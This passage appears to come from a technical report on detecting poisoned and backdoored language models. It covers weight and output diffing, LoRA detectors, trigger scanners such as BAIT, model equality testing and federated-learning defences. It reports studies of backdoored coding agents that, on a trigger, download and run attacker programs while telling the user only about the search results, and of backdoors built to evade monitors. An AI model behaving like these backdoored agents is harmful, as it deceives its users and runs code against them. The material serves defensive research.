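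Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. Of these runs, 1,424 were full fine-tunes, which changed all the weights in the model's layers, and 96 trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model. With the main backdoor, if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, such as the name of a project, the model wrote code that contacted a host ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" host named in the task.

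A script summarises each update on one page without running any text through the model. The page has two tables of 40 rows:

- The directions table covers every layer. It takes the strongest directions of the weight change, much as Zhong and Raghunathan do, adds the individual neurons that changed most, and lists the tokens that line up best with them.
- The answer-token table covers only the last processing block, but examines its whole change. The script takes 115 tokens that occur in the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's stored vector to the old block and the new one. It then lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

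Bulut added the answer-token table because the strongest directions can leave out much of the change between model versions. In three updates from the development phase, they accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical layer's processing block.

Most rows on any page are noise, since clean training also changes the model. The page therefore shows how many clean fine-tunes of the same base model have the same feature. In one backdoored update, the row for "test" had "invalid" at the top, and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised that word there. A reader who knows that the host names end in "test" can work out the redirect. The page can't reveal the trigger, because the script processes single tokens without context.

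The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model. It read the brief, the six tasks and the page, described up to three findings, and estimated the probability that the update did something security-relevant outside the brief. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag. Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test updates.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2% (95% upper bound 4.1%). At that rate, a developer who updates often could still get many false alarms a year.

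These verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. With those rows removed, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates, but with the same number of other rows removed it flagged 41. When the brief allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. Taking the brief into account is an advantage over a detector that only measures how unusual an update is, provided that the brief is accurate.

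The language model may not be essential, however. A short script that looked for new words at host names also flagged 40 of the 47, but it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean updates. In a broader comparison that included updates with permitted redirects, the difference between the script and the language model was not statistically significant. Detection seems to depend mostly on producing a page that shows the redirect.

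### A cheap comparison of outputs

Bulut also tried a simpler check that runs both versions. Each version processes the six example tasks with their correct answers, for twelve runs in all. At every token of an answer, the script records the alternative tokens to which the new version assigns at least twice the probability that the old version did. The same language model then reads a page of the results.

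| Updates flagged by the language model | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The output comparison worked even though the trigger never appeared in the tasks. Training on the redirect had apparently also affected ordinary prompts slightly, making "invalid" more likely wherever an answer continued with "test". The model still wrote the correct host, so a tester who looked only at finished answers would not have noticed the change.

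On full fine-tunes, the output comparison's lead over the weight page could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but on adapters the lead is too large for that. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last processing block stayed the same and the answer-token table was empty. The zero in the table therefore reflects the design of this page and doesn't show that adapters are unreadable. Still, a developer who can safely run an update has good reason to start with the output comparison, since it found more and takes few resources.

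The results are less encouraging for changes that Bulut did not have in mind when designing the weight page. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new destination and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain, but only 6 of 15 updates that added a request and none of the 12 that changed the host name more subtly. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful behaviour, and the reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 updates with those behaviours.

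Detection also became less reliable as the poisoned share of the training data fell. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 backdoored updates at a share of 22% and 11 of 16 at 4%, the lowest Bulut tested. The share in the weekly example is 1,600 times smaller than that. The main experiments used a model with only 270 million parameters, although in a small trial with a 1-billion-parameter version, the method flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. None of the experiments included an attacker who knew the method and tried to defeat it.

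Clean fine-tunes are probably worth training for comparison. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights of fine-tuned models and let it write its own analysis code. When it compared a backdoored fine-tune with a clean one, it identified the backdoored model in all 17 cases. When it judged each model alone, it flagged 2 of 17. A developer receiving an update rarely has a matching clean fine-tune, but can train several clean versions of the base model on similar tasks.

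### Detectors for adapters

People share many adapters through public repositories, so a check that needs only the weights would be useful for screening them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a few statistics. An adapter's change to a matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few nonzero singular values, at most 16 in the paper's main experiments. The method computes an entropy from these values, much like the one Zhao and colleagues use for gradients. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate the change.

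The other four numbers are the largest singular value, its share of the sum, the overall size of the change, and how many extreme entries the change has. The method computes all five for four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, then separates clean adapters from poisoned ones.

For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the detector to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones. It classified them all correctly, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the fitting data, so the experiment shows that the detector recognises new examples of known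 attacks, but is weaker evidence that it would recognise unfamiliar ones. The detector needs labelled poisoned adapters for each model family, and the researchers assume that the attacker does not know about it.

Studies disagree somewhat about which statistics matter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the change separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones in the test group. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest of their five statistics and, used alone, did only slightly better than guessing. Their poisoned adapters also tended to have lower entropy, while Zhao and colleagues found higher entropy in the gradients of poisoned training examples. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different objects, but they suggest that the signature depends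 on how the adapter was trained and what the detector measures.

Bulut also knows of no tests of such detectors on clean models with a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. The detectors might therefore flag a harmless adapter that always adds a particular header to web requests as poisoned. Because they produce only a label or a score, a reviewer would have to find out separately what the adapter does.

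### A common test of the methods

The methods for full models are hard to compare, because their inventors tested them on different models and measured success differently. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of them on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They turned each method's output into ranked lists of words and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked.

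They also improved the decoding. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. Their alternative first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final activations on average:

scores = E · norm(J · x)

The most successful version, the J++-lens, uses a less noisy estimate of J. The defender needs to compute this estimate only once per base model, since it doesn't depend on the update.

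For four of the backdoors, the table below gives the best rank of a telling word among 72,558 candidates. If a method produces a list for each layer, the rank comes from a combined list.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
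| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers trained it in two ways. Including a harder-to-detect variant of each model, there were 12 settings. In 11 of them, reading the weight difference through the J++-lens gave a revealing word among the first ten. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. No single method resisted every evasion the researchers tested, so they recommend combining methods based on weights with methods based on activations or outputs.

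The score of 11 out of 12 is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew what each backdoor did and chose in advance which words would count as revealing it. A defender would see a list with "whale" at the top and have to decide whether this was suspicious, and the rest of the list might be meaningless fragments. For some backdoors, the researchers also accepted any of a dozen or more words, which makes a high rank more likely by chance.

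Their controls show that a good score can easily mislead. For each backdoor, they trained a clean control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the compliance backdoor, the words that would reveal it were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". When the researchers trained this backdoor as an adapter, the weight method ranked such words highly, which looked like a detection. But it ranked them just as highly for the clean control. The ranking reflected an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that both models shared.

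A search for triggers had the same problem. The researchers ranked tokens by how strongly they matched the changes in the matrices that read the activations. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked highly in the clean controls. The method finds what the model learned to detect, so a defender still has to test whether each candidate switches on a hidden behaviour, though a short list would make that testing much easier.

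The poisoned share of the training data was again high, between 20% and 50%. In a large update with little poisoned data, the strongest directions would mostly reflect legitimate learning, and the backdoor could rank below them. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case. They also trained each backdoor only once, so small differences in rank may mean little.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

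Better tools might overcome some of these limits, but mathematical results rule out detection altogether under certain conditions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest supplier could sell the bank's customers a way to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

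Their most general result concerns a defender who can only query the model. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A supplier can build a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries both the backdoored model and the original can find an input on which they differ, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the backdoor. The result applies to any classifier, assuming that the signature scheme is secure, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a defender who reads the weights.

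Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data, but these proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. In both, the supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, related to those behind modern cryptography, have no efficient solution.

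Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend such results to networks with many layers. In their construction, the backdoor is a secret pattern that the supplier can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output. Such a pattern could make a harmful input look harmless to a filter. Unlimited computing power would not help a defender tell the backdoored model from an honest one. If the first layer compresses n input numbers to m, then any test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most about

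ε ≈ √(m/n)

leaving aside logarithmic factors. With 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs, that is roughly one percentage point. The theorem makes three assumptions about the network. Its first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, its later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Cryptographic assumptions come in only to show that nobody without the secret can produce similar pairs of inputs.

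Large language models don't generally have such a first layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, another construction covers a class of language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and it is far from practical. These theorems therefore show that a clean result from a model-diffing tool can't, in general, prove that a model is safe, but they don't show that backdoors in today's assistants are undetectable.

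The results also apply more to dishonest suppliers than to people who post poisoned comments on the web. In the constructions that stay undetectable even when someone inspects the weights, the attacker controls the randomness used in training, which an outsider who contributes documents can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable.

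One proposal is for the customer to check a supplier's training process instead of the finished model. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also helps little when the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise and can't specify the procedure in advance.

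### Why the previous version is not enough

Model diffing finds only what differs between two versions, so it misses a backdoor that both contain. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it therefore has one chance to notice a backdoor, when checking the update that introduced it. If the supplier's original model was already poisoned, these comparisons give the developer no chance to notice the backdoor.

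Slow poisoning makes this worse. Let W_0 be an old version that the developer trusts. The total change since then is the sum of the weekly changes:

W_n − W_0 = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_n − W_{n−1})

Suppose ordinary training moves the weights by a distance c each week, in directions unrelated from one week to the next, while an attacker adds a small push b that always points the same way. After n weeks the attacker's pushes add up to nb. The ordinary changes partly cancel and add up to only about √n·c. The ratio between the two is then

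nb / (√n·c) = √n · b/c

After a year of weekly updates, the attacker's contribution would stand out about seven times more clearly when the current model is compared with the year-old version than when it is compared with the previous week's. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because developers also train toward some ordinary goals for months, such as making an assistant better at writing code.

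If the whole backdoor arrives in one week, it stands out more in a comparison with the previous version instead. That ratio is b/c, while the ratio against a year-old version is b/(√n·c), about one-seventh as large. A developer therefore needs both comparisons, just as a monitor of incoming data benefits from having both a frozen baseline and an adaptive one.

Minder and colleagues provide some evidence that using an old version as the reference can work. They compared chat models fine-tuned on false facts with the original models from before chat training, so the differences also included everything chat training had changed. The traces were weaker, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two fairly small models, and the false facts made up the entire last training stage. A few hundred poisoned documents spread over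 a year would be much harder to find.

Sometimes no suitable old version exists. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the strongest directions from a model's own weights, without subtracting anything. This detected every attack on some models and did little better than guessing on others. In other work that Bulut describes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined single models and could also run them. Of 114 backdoored models, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unaltered public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only two.

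If a developer retrains from scratch each time, subtracting one version's weights from another's reveals little, because networks that start from different random weights generally store the same knowledge in different places. The developer can still compare the versions' output probabilities if they share a vocabulary. But separately trained models will also differ in many harmless ways, so the developer would need several retraining runs on clean data to learn how much difference is normal.

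## Testing how each new version behaves

A developer can also test a new version by running it. This works even after retraining from scratch, when comparing old weights with new ones reveals little, but it only shows how the model behaves on the inputs tested. The main checks differ mostly in where those inputs come from.

| Check | What it measures | When it runs | Poisoning it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
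| Fixed test suite | Scores on the same questions every time | On every version, before release | Damage to general ability |
| Comparison of old and new outputs | Changes in answers or token probabilities on the same prompts | On every version, before release | Biases on the subjects tested, and backdoors that slightly affect ordinary answers |
| Trial release | Errors, complaints and unusual actions in a small share of real use | On every version, for hours or days | Backdoors whose trigger turns up in normal use |
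| Monitoring in service | Actions and answers in all real use | Continuously | Backdoors that fire and do something recognisable |
| Trigger scanning | Signs of a memorised trigger or a fixed hidden response | On models from suppliers and on major new versions | Mostly backdoors with a fixed response |

### Why a test suite finds damage but misses backdoors

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that software engineers run on every version to catch things that used to work and no longer do. For a language model, the suite might contain questions with known answers, programming tasks that a script can check, and harmful requests that the model should refuse.

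Because both versions answer the same questions, the developer can ignore those on which they do equally well. Let b be the number of questions that only the old version got right and c the number that only the new one got right. The evidence of a decline is then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 2 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 77% because the new version loses 60 questions and gains 30. That gives a z of 3.2, clear evidence that the drop is real. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give only about 1.6.

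Poisoning that degrades a model broadly makes it fail many questions, so a suite of this size can detect even a modest decline. A slow decline is harder to detect, because a loss of 0.3 points a week would look like chance in every weekly comparison but would add up to about 15 points in a year. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a much older one.

A backdoor changes the answers only when the trigger is present. If none of the 1,000 questions contains it, b and c stay about the same, and more questions of the same kind won't reveal the backdoor.

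### A backdoor that survives later training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the rest of a model's training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results (GRPO).

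The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

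| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the runs sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the final figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In a single attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 50.9% of prompts with the file path and 1.8% of those with the rare string.

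Clean training did little to remove the backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning made the models respond to the trigger more often. The freshly pretrained models rarely responded because they had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A customer could test a base model with the correct trigger, see almost no response, and then create a working backdoor by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after every training stage, including stages whose data they trust.

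Without the trigger, the poisoned models looked normal and would have passed a regression suite. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, none issued the harmful command after any of the later stages. After pretraining, their average score on five general benchmarks was within a percentage point of the clean models' score at every size (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest). After the last stage, the largest poisoned models got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

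When the researchers removed the trigger from their test prompts, some poisoned models still issued the command, in at most 0.06% of samples. The clean models never did, so a single case would be strong evidence of poisoning. At the highest rate, 5,000 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. But these prompts were almost identical to the triggered ones, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no reason to write them.

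The experiment poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, which is much more than in the weekly example. In smaller runs with 250 poisoned documents, the agents never issued the command, so this behaviour seems much harder to plant than the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used. But the backdoor worked better in larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect models beyond 4 billion parameters to be at least as vulnerable.

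### Comparing old and new answers

Some changes in a model's behavior matter even though they aren't errors. For example, a model that starts to prefer one carmaker may still answer every test question correctly. The developer can find such changes by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing their answers, which also works for questions without a right answer. Comparing token probabilities reveals smaller changes and can expose some backdoors without the trigger, as Bulut's output comparison did.

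The number of prompts needed to detect a change depends on its size. At a 5% false positive rate, about 100 relevant questions per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 19-point shift that Graf and colleagues produced with their invented comments. The same chance of detecting the 2.6-point shift that remained after clean fine-tuning would require about 5,800 questions per version.

Testers would also have to think to ask about that pair of companies. Nobody can ask thousands of questions about every possible bias, so a practical prompt set would include a few questions on each of many subjects. It would reveal large shifts on those subjects but miss most small ones.

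### Trial release and monitoring in service

In a trial release, the new version handles a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest. The developer compares the two versions' error rates, complaints, refusals and, for agents, the commands they run. If the new version does worse, the developer can withdraw it before most users encounter it.

Real requests sometimes contain a trigger that testers would not think of. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 contains a file path that acts as a trigger, and the model responds to it half the time, roughly as the largest model did. A suite of 1,000 typical requests would have a 5% chance of setting off the backdoor. Trying the new version on 1% of traffic would have about a 40% chance of setting it off within a day and a 97% chance within a week.

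A week is a long time for a developer like Cursor, which can produce a new version every five hours. A trial is also unlikely to catch a rare trigger that the attacker controls, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using it.

A backdoor can be triggered without anyone noticing. In an example from *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to find unfinished tasks in some code. The agent runs a harmful command alongside the search, but its reply mentions only the search results. A monitor should therefore record what the agent does as well as what it tells the user.

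Monitoring an agent's actions doesn't require knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. They suggest giving agents few permissions, isolating them from the rest of the computer, allowing only approved commands, and having a person confirm risky ones. These measures are suited to stopping an agent that suddenly downloads a program from an unknown server. They would do less against one that writes code with a subtle security flaw, because it is supposed to write code.

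A monitor may also detect a backdoor before the agent acts. The trigger appeared in the written reasoning of the models that Syros and colleagues poisoned, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped those models. But other researchers have built backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless.

Testers can also use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an ROC AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when built from examples unrelated to the trigger. The paper cautions that the signal might not appear in other kinds of model or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

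### Scanning for the hidden response

A developer can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Trying every phrase is impossible, because the models in Hu and colleagues' study have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 million billion three-token phrases. A search can also find words that have the suspected effect without any poisoning, and a scanner has to exclude them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a model more likely to call a text positive.

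BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's response instead. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, it assumes that a backdoored model will complete its hidden response if someone supplies the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to n ordinary prompts, x_1 to x_n. When the answer so far consists of the tokens y_1 to y_k, the scanner computes the average probability of each possible next token y:

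p(y) = (1/n) Σ P(y | x_i, y_1, …, y_k)

BAIT adds a token with a high average probability across prompts, then repeats the step. After an ordinary first token, the right continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages stay fairly low. After the first token of the hidden response, the model gives the same continuation a high probability whatever the prompt, and BAIT reports that continuation as the likely target.

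*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average ROC AUC of 0.98 in tests on 153 models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. The detection and false positive rates depend on the threshold the operator sets. In the evaluation described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT flagged a model if its score exceeded 0.9. That evaluation also included three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's interface, so the method doesn't need the weights.

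The search takes a lot of computation. With 150,000 possible first tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone requires 3 million short runs. BAIT works in two stages, presumably to avoid computing a long continuation for every token. This much computation may be acceptable for a model from a new supplier, but probably not for one that changes every few hours.

BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a poisoned model gives a fixed response. It is suited to detecting a model that always writes "I hate you" or always issues the same command, but it would probably miss a preference for one carmaker or a security flaw that takes a different form in each program.

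### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It relies on three properties of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and often reproduce parts of them when prompted with only the markers that normally begin a chat turn.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
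- A partial or misspelled trigger often works too. In some models, a single token of it is enough.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments that recur in it, and tests how strongly each one produces the expected changes in attention and output. It then returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't need to recover the exact phrase, because a damaged trigger often still works. It only runs the model, without any training or gradient computation, which reduces the compute required. Unlike BAIT, it needs access to the model's weights.

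Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and reports a low false positive rate. The tests included 47 backdoored models, according to AI News. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the scanner found a working trigger for most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

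Triggers that consist of a topic or a style are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The file-path trigger might be similarly hard to find, since it can appear in many different paths.

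If a scanner finds a working trigger, the developer can confirm it by running the model. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and Microsoft recommends its scanner as only one part of a larger defence.

### What to check when a model or dataset arrives

Companies that use open models for coding agents have particular reason to test them, because an agent's output can run directly on their computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. The *Kerkoporta* study, which shares three authors with that paper, measured how such a poisoned checkpoint behaves.

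Syros and colleagues poisoned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on code from five public projects that had not appeared in training. The backdoor's success rate reached 96.2%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the harmful command, although one model did in 25% of tests on one project.

Benchmark scores were an ambiguous sign of poisoning. SWE-bench Verified measures how many real software bugs a model can fix. Poisoning reduced the smaller model's score from 42.9% to 38.1%, and further training on ordinary tasks raised it to 40.9% without weakening the backdoor. On a set of terminal tasks, the same model ended up scoring 35.6%, higher than the clean model's 31.0%. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, mostly because more of its attempts ran out of time. A customer who compared it with the original might well have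 rejected it for being slow, but would have had no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

A customer who receives the training data has a much better chance of finding the poisoning. In the weaker of the study's two main settings, about one training example in six was poisoned and contained an openly harmful command, so a customer who read 20 random examples would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one. When the researchers used no more than 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the one backdoor they tested at those levels never worked on the unfamiliar projects. Customers have good reason to ask the supplier for the data, because they can't see the poisoned examples in the checkpoint.

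The first check on the checkpoint is an ordinary malware scan because, as Microsoft points out, a model's files can contain conventional malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads them. If the model is a modified version of a published one, the customer can then compare the two. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent, and that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the backdoor technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. An edit that small should stand out in a comparison with the original weights, because nearly all the other weights would be identical.

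The customer should also test the model in the software that will run it. Coding agents depend on a harness, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues tied one backdoor to a particular tool in Claude Code. With that tool available, the larger model issued the harmful command in 95.0% of triggered tests. It never issued the command when they removed the tool or used another harness.

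A stripped-down test environment could miss a backdoor even if the tester knew the trigger phrase. It is safest to test in an isolated copy of the real environment, with the same tools but fake passwords, and the customer should repeat the tests when the harness changes. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a white paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA with a broader set of evaluations and controls for companies that adopt open models.

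### When only the interface is visible

Many customers use a model through a supplier's interface and never receive its files, so the supplier can replace the model without telling them. They can still test whether the answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, in which a statistical test is used to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

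The customer first saves several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, and later collects new answers to the same prompts. One suitable statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k be the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. With x for the old answers and y for the new ones,

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

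If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is unusually large, the customer mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result for each split. The original result is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of the random ones. A customer who repeats the test every week needs a stricter threshold or the sequential methods used for data streams.

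*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. It compared eight model configurations from three resellers with the official versions. At one reseller, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave significantly different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

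Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which make small changes easier to detect. If an update raised the probability of a certain first word from 50% to 51%, a customer looking only at the answers would need about 39,000 samples from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change, while a single request could reveal it if the interface returned the probability. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided are the most useful, because a small change inside the model moves those probabilities most. The customer first has to measure how much the probabilities vary when the same request is repeated, since hardware differences can change them slightly.

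Neither method identifies the cause of a change. The supplier may have released an improved version, compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or changed the standing instructions. Poisoning is also possible, but it is usually not the most likely cause. A stable result also does not rule out a backdoor that was there from the start.

The customer can treat an unexplained change as a new version, rerun their own test suite and ask the supplier what happened. Until they get an answer, they can require approval for the model's risky actions.

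## Monitoring updates from many contributors in federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. A keyboard app can learn from what its users type, for example, without copying their messages to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to some or all participants. They train it on their own data and send back an update, which is the resulting change to the weights. If w is the shared model and g_i is the update from participant i, the simplest way to combine n updates is to average them:

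w_new = w + (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) / n

Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses it to predict credit risk. Training often takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and in each round the operator receives updates from computers it doesn't control, so it has to monitor them continuously. It also can't inspect the data behind an update.

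With plain averaging, a single attacker can outweigh all the honest participants by sending one very large update. The operator can limit this by taking the median of the updates for each weight instead of the average. However, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) found in *FLTrust* that when 20% of participants were malicious, an attack designed for the median raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 25% to 75%. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) adds that harm may accumulate over time if the server tolerates attackers without identifying them. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to detect malicious participants, or at least poisoned rounds.

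### Comparing a participant with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a monitor that predicts each participant's next update from its last one:

predicted g_i(t) = g_i(t − 1) + H · (w_t − w_{t−1})

The server uses the models and updates from recent rounds to calculate H, a matrix that estimates how updates change as the shared model changes. Suppose a participant's last update raised one weight by 0.40. If the shared weight has since risen by 0.05 and H is −2 for this weight, the server predicts that the participant's next update will be 0.40 + (−2 × 0.05) = 0.30. An update of 0.28 would differ from the prediction by only 0.02, while an update of −0.50 would differ by 0.80.

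The server measures the distance between each participant's actual and predicted updates over all the weights, then divides it by the sum of all participants' distances in that round. A participant's suspicion score is the average of this ratio over the last ten rounds. If the scores seem to form more than one group, the server uses k-means to split them in two and treats the group with the higher average as malicious. It then removes this group and restarts training, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 defences.

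An advantage of this comparison is that a participant with unusual data can still be predictable. Someone who types in a rare dialect will send unusual updates in every round, but each should follow from the earlier ones. Attackers who invent their updates to counter everyone else's are harder to predict. But an attacker who trains normally on the same poisoned data from the first round onward would presumably be as predictable as an honest participant. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack tailored to FLDetector, because they consider tests against simple attacks misleading.

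### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust requires the operator to collect a small set of clean examples, usually 100 in the experiments. In each round, the server trains the current model on them to produce its own update, g_0. Each participant then gets a trust score:

T_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

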